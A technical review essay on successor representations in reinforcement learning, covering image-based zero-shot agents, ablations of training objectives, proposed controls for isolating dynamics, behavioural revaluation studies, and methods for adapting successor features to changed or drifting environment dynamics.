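Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, observe that zero-shot agents do much worse from images than from body states. They attribute this to the usual practice of training the image encoder with the successor loss. They map which pixels the encoder responds to for a simulated walker and a four-legged robot, and find that it responds to regions irrelevant to the dynamics.

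Such maps cover a few images and are only illustrations. In a more specific analysis, Sun and colleagues trained three versions of HILP, the method whose feature distances estimate numbers of steps, and measured how well each version's predictions tracked the returns of recorded trajectories on the walker's standing task. One version received body states, one received images, and one received images through an encoder that they had trained separately. All three predicted immediate rewards well. The predicted long-run values tracked the returns closely for the versions with body states and the separate encoder, but only weakly for the version that learned from images with the usual loss. The base features were therefore adequate, and the failure was in the part that depends on the dynamics.

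Their encoder learns to predict the next features from the current image and the action, and to predict the action from two successive images. It then repeats both tasks with a masked image that keeps only the pixels that most influence the predicted value. Adding this encoder to HILP raised the average return from 231 to 396 on the walker, from 305 to 406 on the four-legged robot and from 34 to 43 on a robot arm. It made no difference on the cheetah (599 and 598).

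It is tempting to conclude that training on the dynamics fixed the features, but another of their ablations points elsewhere. It used the full method, which also includes a new kind of policy network:

| image encoder on the walker, with the new policy network | average return |
|---|---|
| trained with the successor loss | 345 |
| trained to predict next features and actions | 341 |
| the same, plus masked images | 439 |

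Predicting the next features and actions gained nothing over the successor loss. The whole improvement came from the masks, so it reflects where in the image the network looks. The masks come from the successor features' value estimates, which are supposed to be the faulty part, and the paper doesn't explain why they are still a good guide.

The comparison with other methods, all learning from images, points the same way. Each score is an average over four tasks, four datasets and four seeds:

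| method | walker | four-legged robot | cheetah | robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder features | 317 | 234 | 218 | 25 |
| next-state prediction features | 401 | 231 | 303 | 32 |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 140 | 179 | 103 | 31 |
| forward-backward | 115 | 183 | 184 | 40 |
| HILP | 238 | 232 | 454 | 32 |
| HILP with both additions | 453 | 355 | 543 | 41 |

An autoencoder only has to reproduce the image, so its features need no information about transitions. Yet on three of the four bodies they beat both Laplacian eigenvectors and forward-backward representations, the two leading methods in the 2023 comparison on body states. The drop in score from body states to images depends on the implementation. In Bagatella and colleagues' experiments, forward-backward representations lost only about 30%.

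### Changing only the training objective

Two recent studies separate the causes more cleanly by holding the network and the data fixed and changing only what the network learns to predict, though neither tests successor features.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO agents with the same layers on images of a labyrinth with six successive left-or-right choices. PPO trains its policy directly, whereas DQN derives its policy from action values. After training, they computed the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of states. DQN gave similar features to mirror-image states, where swapping the two states and relabelling the actions leaves all transitions and rewards unchanged. PPO gave similar features to states with the same best action.

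Both agents learned to solve the labyrinth from the same kind of images, so neither the pixels nor the architecture can explain the difference in their features. A third agent learned values as DQN does but collected data as PPO does, and its features resembled DQN's. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are mirror images, so the two kinds of pairs overlap too little to explain the results.

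Value learning depends on the reward as well as the transitions, so this is not yet evidence about dynamics. The method would suit successor features well, though, because the two theories make opposite predictions about mirror images. With a reward at both ends of the corridor, states 1 and 4 have the same value, 5.50, so a network that predicts only values can treat them alike. But their rows in M are 3.61 apart, the largest distance between any pair. Halvagal and colleagues list successor representations among the methods they haven't explored.

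*Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, 2026) compares two identical video encoders trained on short clips of the walker, one to reconstruct the clip and the other to predict the features of hidden parts of it. Linear read-outs fitted to the frozen features recovered the walker's physical state with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.78 from the reconstruction features and 0.47 from the predictive ones. The action was also easier to recover from the reconstruction features (0.44 against 0.23).

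By this measure, the reconstruction encoder, which learned how the clips look, preserved more of the physics. But error grew less over long chains of predictions with the predictive features, averaging 6.5 times the single-step error, compared with 8.0 times with the reconstruction features.

Kosova and Croce also encoded the same two frames after different earlier frames and measured how much the features changed. The predictive features changed by about 0.9 times the normal change between neighbouring parts of a clip, and the reconstruction features by 0.1 times or less. This test would be a useful addition to the Atari plots because it keeps the frames' pixels fixed and varies only what came before them. The study covers one environment and doesn't establish that the dependence on earlier frames made the long predictions more accurate.

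### Controls that would isolate the dynamics

Three simple controls could separate the contribution of the transitions from the rest, and none of these studies reports any of them.

The simplest test is to set the discount to zero. M then becomes the identity matrix, and the network predicts only which sets the current screen belongs to. Any score the agent still gets comes from the architecture, the sets and the images. Zhu and colleagues tried only discounts of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, which gave returns of 650, 682 and 553 in the maze. They were testing how far ahead the agent should plan, and they kept the base features the same.

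Another is to shuffle the successors, by replacing the next screen in each recorded step with a random screen from the data. The images, the discount and the loss remain as they were. If a set contains a fraction p of the screens, the correct prediction becomes

1[x is in the set] + γp/(1 − γ).

For the set {4} in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the shuffled targets are (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 3.25), whereas the real successors give (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97). The shuffled targets are on the same scale but no longer distinguish states 1, 2 and 3. However, this control destroys the visual continuity between successive screens as well as the transitions, so a drop in the score would still not prove that the features reflect the dynamics.

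The third control avoids that problem by keeping every image and changing only where actions lead. In the closest existing experiment, Chua and colleagues made a four-room environment slippery for the second of two tasks without changing its layout. They reported the agents' returns but not whether the features changed.

### A decisive test

An invisible wall between states 2 and 3 of the corridor leaves all four images as they were. The distance between the rows of M for states 2 and 3 rises from 1.69 to 10.05, while the distance for states 1 and 2 hardly moves, from 1.56 to 1.41. Features that reflect the dynamics should change in the same pattern, and features that reflect only appearance should not change at all. The same idea works in any small maze with images as input:

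1. Build two versions of the maze, A and B, with identical images but different transitions. The change has to be one that the exact features register, which rules out a uniformly slippery floor if P is symmetric.
2. Record the same number of steps from every screen in both versions. Otherwise the features could differ simply because the network saw some screens more often.
3. Train the same architecture on each version with the same sets and the same starting weights, and repeat with several seeds.
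4. Compute the similarity of the features for all pairs of states, and correlate it with the similarities between the rows of M for each version.

The test is whether a network's features correlate more strongly with the matrix of its own version than with that of the other. Both versions have the same images, so appearance contributes equally to the two correlations and cancels out of their difference. If that difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, the features don't reflect the change in dynamics. As a check on the procedure, networks trained with a discount of zero or with shuffled successors should show no difference. Freezing all the networks and fitting values for many rewards with a linear layer would then measure how much the transitions contribute to the features' usefulness.

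Researchers can't feasibly compute the exact matrix for Atari games. But they can save and restore an emulator's state, so they could estimate the visits by playing at random many times from the same point. They could also change a game's rules without changing its graphics.

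## What happens when the environment's dynamics change?

The successor representation M stays valid when only the reward changes, but a new wall makes it outdated because M sums the old transitions over many steps.

### How far one changed transition spreads

Suppose only the transitions out of one state s change, and let the row vector d hold the new probabilities minus the old ones. The new successor representation is

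M_new(x, ·) = M(x, ·) + M(x, s) · c, with c = γdM/(1 − γ(dM)(s)),

where (dM)(s) is the entry of dM for state s. Every row changes by a multiple of the same vector c, and the multiple is the expected number of visits from x to s. If a wall appears between states 2 and 3 of the corridor, an agent that always steps right has d = (0, 1, −1, 0) and c = (0, 9, −0.9, −8.1). Row 1 becomes (1, 9, 0, 0) and row 2 becomes (0, 10, 0, 0). Rows 3 and 4 stay the same, because the agent never gets from there to state 2. A random walk can get from any state to any other, which is why the wall changes all of its rows.

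Temporal-difference learning doesn't use this formula and corrects only the row of the state the agent has just left, using a target that contains the old predictions. Suppose the agent bumps into the wall repeatedly and replaces row 2 with the target each time. The predicted number of visits to state 4 starts at 8.10, shrinks by only 10% per bump, and is still 0.80 after 22 bumps. Row 1 doesn't change until the agent steps from 1 to 2 again, so with a reward in state 4, state 1 keeps its old value of 7.29 until then.

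The successor matrix M contains enough information for a faster repair. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) shows that transition matrices and successor matrices correspond one to one. An agent could therefore recover the transition matrix P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, correct one row, and compute the new M = (I − γP)⁻¹. But this requires the complete matrix M, and it is planning with a model of the environment, which the successor representation was meant to avoid.

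### Revaluation experiments

Psychologists use this weakness to test whether people learn something like a successor representation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the last two pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes:

- In reward revaluation, the sequences stay the same and the two rewards swap places.
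- In transition revaluation, the two final pictures swap places, and each keeps its reward.

Finally, participants choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. Either change reverses the correct choice. An agent that stores only values fails both tests, and an agent that plans with a model passes both. A successor learner passes the reward test because the opening picture's row still lists the right final picture, and only that picture's reward has changed. It fails the transition test because the row still lists the old final picture.

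In an experiment with 58 participants, people adapted better to new rewards than to new transitions. They still adapted to new transitions better than a pure successor learner would, but took longer to answer. A mixture of successor learning and planning fits this pattern.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger version with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, who chose paths through a ten-state environment. In one condition, policy revaluation, a new reward appears in a state that the learned policy rarely visits. New weights aren't always enough in this case, even though the dynamics stay fixed. If the reward in the corridor moves to state 1, the agent that always steps right predicts a value of 0 in states 2, 3 and 4, because it expects no visits to state 1 from those states.

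Musial and colleagues conclude that people probably use something like the successor representation of a random policy. Planning, stored values and a mixture of the two could not explain people's choices, but a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions might explain them. The design also separates the strategies less cleanly than the predictions suggest. In simulations of the task, successor learners showed the expected pattern only with strong discounting, and they failed every kind of revaluation when discounting was weak.

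### Early attempts to move features between environments

Early work on proto-value functions mostly kept the transitions fixed. *Proto-transfer Learning in Markov Decision Processes Using Spectral Methods* reused the eigenvectors of an empty 12-by-12 grid after moving the reward to the opposite corner or the centre. The agent learned new weights and reached the goal in every run. The test was easy because the agent kept 130 eigenvectors for 144 states, enough to represent almost any value function.

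The same paper also extended the eigenvectors of a 10-by-10 grid to larger ones with the Nyström extension:

| size of the new grid | runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 by 11 | 91.6% |
| 12 by 12 | 94.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 96% |
| 20 by 20 | 100% |

The method worked only if the reward was not in or next to the added area. The paper leaves moved obstacles to future work.

If a wall separates states 2 and 3 of the corridor and the reward is in state 4, the values are (0, 0, 4.5, 5.5). The best fit with the open corridor's two smoothest eigenvectors is about (−0.64, 1.20, 3.80, 5.64), an error of 22%. It gives state 2 a positive value although the agent can no longer reach the reward from there. The walled corridor's two smoothest eigenvectors, which are constant on each side of the wall, reduce the error to 10%.

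Lehnert and Littman objected that successor features assume fixed transitions and that agents have to relearn these features for each new task. They proposed that agents instead keep a grouping of states that preserves the rewards following any sequence of actions. In their 3-by-3 grid, where entering the right-hand column gives a reward of 1, all cells in a column are equivalent, so three groups are enough. The agent can keep the groups in a new task and learn only the transitions between them, which takes less data.

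This works as long as states that were grouped together remain equivalent. If the floor becomes equally slippery everywhere, the states in each column are still equivalent. If a wall blocks the way into the right-hand column in one row only, the state it blocks is no longer equivalent to the rest of its column, but the old grouping still treats them as the same.

### Training on several environments at once

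Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) show in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that training on data from many environments does not solve the problem of changing dynamics for forward-backward representations, the pairs of networks that approximate the successor measure for many policies. In their mazes, the agent sees only its coordinates, so the same input can come from layouts with different walls.

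Suppose half of the recorded steps in every state come from the open corridor and half from the walled one. The loss compares each state with the next one and contains nothing about which corridor the step came from. Its exact solution is therefore the successor measure of a corridor with averaged transition probabilities, in which the door between states 2 and 3 opens on half of all attempts. For a random walk and a reward in state 4, the values are:

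| | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 | state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open corridor | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |
| walled corridor | 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| average of the two | 0.77 | 0.94 | 3.56 | 4.73 |
| learned from mixed steps | 1.31 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 4.19 |

Bobrin and colleagues describe the problem as averaging the futures of different environments. The last row differs from that average because the loss combines steps from both corridors into trajectories that are impossible in either. Under the learned model, it is therefore worthwhile to keep trying a locked door, even though the door will stay locked.

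Averaging the dynamics of different layouts can ruin a policy. Suppose an agent is midway between two doors, with the goal behind them. Only the left door opens in one layout, and only the right door opens in the other. In the learned model each door opens half the time, so the best plan is to walk to one of them and keep pushing, which never works in the layout where that door stays shut.

Bobrin and colleagues call this interference. In their four-room grids, the plain model produced nearly the same values and policy for almost every layout, and the policy ran into walls. They also plot the action the model prefers in one state for many random task vectors z. Most vectors lead to the same action after training on a single layout, but not after training on a mixture. These plots are harder to interpret than the failures, since different vectors stand for different rewards and often should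 lead to different actions.

### What the theorem bounds

Their theorem considers k environments and rewards no larger than R. The average loss compared with the best policy is at most

3R/(1 − γ) · (ε_k + Δ).

Here ε_k is the worst error over the k environments when one pair of networks approximates the successor measures of all their optimal policies as well as possible. Δ is the additional error from limited data and imperfect training. Adding an environment can't lower ε_k, because a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller.

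The theorem doesn't prove that more environments make an agent worse, because an upper bound on the loss can rise while the loss itself falls. More environments can also bring more data and a smaller Δ, as Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge. The bound is also loose. No policy can lose more than 2R/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the two errors add up to less than 2/3.

### Telling the networks which environment they are in

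The first remedy, Belief-FB, adds a transformer that infers the environment from a short recording of movement without rewards. The transformer ignores the order of the steps and outputs a vector h. In training, a second network predicts each next state from the current state, the action and h, so h must contain whatever distinguishes one environment's dynamics from another's. The forward network then receives h along with the task vector z. The backward network doesn't receive h, because including it made the results worse.

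Rotation-FB also draws z from a cluster around h during training, whereas the standard method draws it evenly from a sphere. Environments with different dynamics therefore use different regions of the sphere. The clusters have to be tight enough not to overlap but wide enough to contain varied policies.

A second theorem replaces k in the bound with the number of environments in the largest cluster, assuming that each cluster has its own network weights. The actual method shares one forward and one backward network among all clusters, so the theorem supports the idea more than the implementation.

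The experiments used 30 training layouts and 20 new test layouts for both the four-room grid and a continuous maze. In a third task, a simulated ant had to walk forward in wind. The 16 training wind directions came from three quarters of the circle, and the four test directions came from the remaining quarter. Before each test, the agent received one trajectory of random exploration in the new environment. The table shows success rates for the mazes and returns for the ant, averaged over five seeds. The labelled version of the forward-backward model receives a separate code for each training environment.

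| method | four rooms, training | four rooms, new | maze, training | maze, new | ant, training | ant, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random actions | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −190 | 250 |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 340 | 290 |
| forward-backward | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 |
| forward-backward with labels | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
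| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

Bobrin and colleagues report a gain of up to twofold for Rotation-FB, which matches its comparison with HILP in the training environments. In new four-room layouts, Rotation-FB scored three times as high as HILP. They also write that forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenvectors did no better than random actions in the mazes, though both methods' average scores were slightly higher than those of random actions.

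Part of the gain comes from information that the plain methods never receive. An agent that sees only coordinates can't know where the walls are, whatever features it uses. But information about the new environment wasn't enough by itself. An earlier method that uses this information to correct the reward for the change in dynamics had a success rate of 0.18 in new four-room layouts, in the researchers' own implementation.

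### Ignoring, averaging or memorising the dynamics

The scores in the training environments help to explain the failures in new ones. A model that averages several environments does badly even in those it trained on, as the plain forward-backward model did when it scored 0.25 in the four rooms. A model tied to particular environments does well there and fails elsewhere. With labels, the success rate fell from 0.90 in the training environments to 0.10 in new ones, and the ant in new winds did worse than with random actions. A code for one layout contains no information about how that layout resembles another. The successor representation of the open corridor is also specific to one environment, and it is exact only until the wall appears. Features that don't depend on the dynamics, such as coordinates, remain valid when the dynamics change, but the agent has to learn the effect of every new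 wall from the reward.

Belief-FB avoids averaging without memorising because similar dynamics can have similar vectors h. For the ant, the vectors lay almost on a circle, in the order of the wind directions, and the vectors for the four new directions took their correct places on it. Performance rose quickly with the number of training layouts, up to about 25, and then levelled off. Bobrin and colleagues take this as agreement with their theorem, but the growing term in the bound suggests the opposite. More likely, the transformer needs many layouts before it can place a new one.

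The method depends on a trajectory that reveals what has changed, so an agent that never tries a door can't infer that it is locked. Trajectories shorter than one 100-step episode gave poor results, and Bobrin and colleagues warn that in more complex environments, random exploration may miss the states that reveal the change.

### Dynamics that drift

Belief-FB infers one fixed environment per trajectory. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies dynamics that keep changing. In a 3D four-room environment, the chance that a random action replaces the chosen one follows a noisy wave. In tests with four simulated bodies, from a cheetah to a humanoid, the body's mass changes every ten episodes. The agent observes neither the chance of a random action nor the mass.

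Their agent starts from the successor features that Chua, Ghosh and colleagues train on real rewards, and keeps several copies of the network's weights, u₁ to u_K. Ordinary learning changes only u₁. After each learning step, every copy also moves towards its neighbours:

change in u_k ∝ (1/C_k) · [g_{k−1}(u_{k−1} − u_k) + g_k(u_{k+1} − u_k)].

The capacity C_k grows along the chain and the flow g_k shrinks, so later copies change more slowly. The last copy also decays slightly towards zero. Fast copies follow the current dynamics, while slow ones pull the network back towards what it learned over a longer period. This design comes from a model of how synapses retain memories.

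Over five seeds, agents that protected old knowledge did better than agents that reset parts of their networks to stay adaptable. The best agent overall combined the chain of copies with successor features. But when the mass changes were 25% of the largest the simulator could handle, applying the chain to ordinary action values worked best. At 50% and 100%, successor features were better. Six or nine copies worked better than three or none. Larger networks without the chain didn't catch up, so the extra weights alone don't explain the result.

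These agents never identify the current dynamics. Their slow copies retain something closer to a compromise between past dynamics, which seems to conflict with the mazes, where averaging failed. The difference is probably that old behavior remains more useful after some changes than others. A heavier humanoid still has to walk forward, so an old solution is a useful starting point, whereas a moved door can make the old action useless. Chua and colleagues tested no layout changes, and they measured returns but not whether the successor features followed the drift.

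### Dynamics as an input

*Robust Successor Features* treats the dynamics the way successor features treat the reward. It assumes that the transition probabilities of every environment are a weighted mix of a few known base dynamics, with weights p. The corridor with the heavy door, for example, is 0.1 times the open corridor plus 0.9 times the walled one. For each state and action, the network outputs a table τ with a row for each base dynamics and a column for each base feature, and

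Q(s, a) = p · τ(s, a, z, q) · w.

The reward weights w combine the columns and the dynamics weights p combine the rows. The inputs z and q describe the reward and the dynamics for which the stored policy is optimal. The network needs q because long-run visits are not a weighted mix of the visits in the base environments, as the corridor table showed. If p differs from q, only the first step follows the new dynamics. With p for the open corridor and q for the walled one, stepping right from state 1 appears to lead to state 2 and then to a wall, so a reward in state 4 appears unreachable even though the corridor is open.

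The paper extends the guarantee for generalized policy improvement, which picks the best action across stored policies, to changed dynamics. The extra loss depends on κ, a bound on the summed differences between the next-state probabilities of the new and stored dynamics. One term multiplies the largest κ among the stored tasks by 2γ/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,800 for γ = 0.9, while the corresponding factor for a difference in reward weights is 20. To keep this term small, every stored task must have dynamics close to the new ones, since any of them can determine the action. With γ = 0.9, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once κ passes about 0.011.

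The experiment used a 3-by-4 grid with one blocked cell, an exit worth +1 and another worth −1. A move succeeds with probability p and otherwise goes sideways. All agents with access to both kinds of variation trained on success probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95, each with two step costs, and faced 620 combinations in between or nearby. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| agent | correct actions | average error in action values |
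|---|---|---|
| robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| trained with varying dynamics only | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| trained with varying rewards only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| universal successor features | 86.7% | 0.131 |

Universal successor features did not take the dynamics as input, and their error was lowest just below a success probability of 0.8, the average of the two training values. The agent trained only at 0.8 had its lowest error at almost the same point. In a new environment, an agent that has averaged over its training environments can therefore look the same as one that has learned a single environment.

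In the test, every agent had the true reward weights, and the robust agents also had the true dynamics weights. Every success probability tested lay between the two used in training, so the agents only had to interpolate. Lowering the success probability from 0.95 to 0.65 changes the next-state probabilities by 0.6 in total, far beyond the range where the bound is informative for γ = 0.9. The good results therefore depend on the network's ability to interpolate between dynamics, in a grid with 11 free cells and with base dynamics that the designers supplied.
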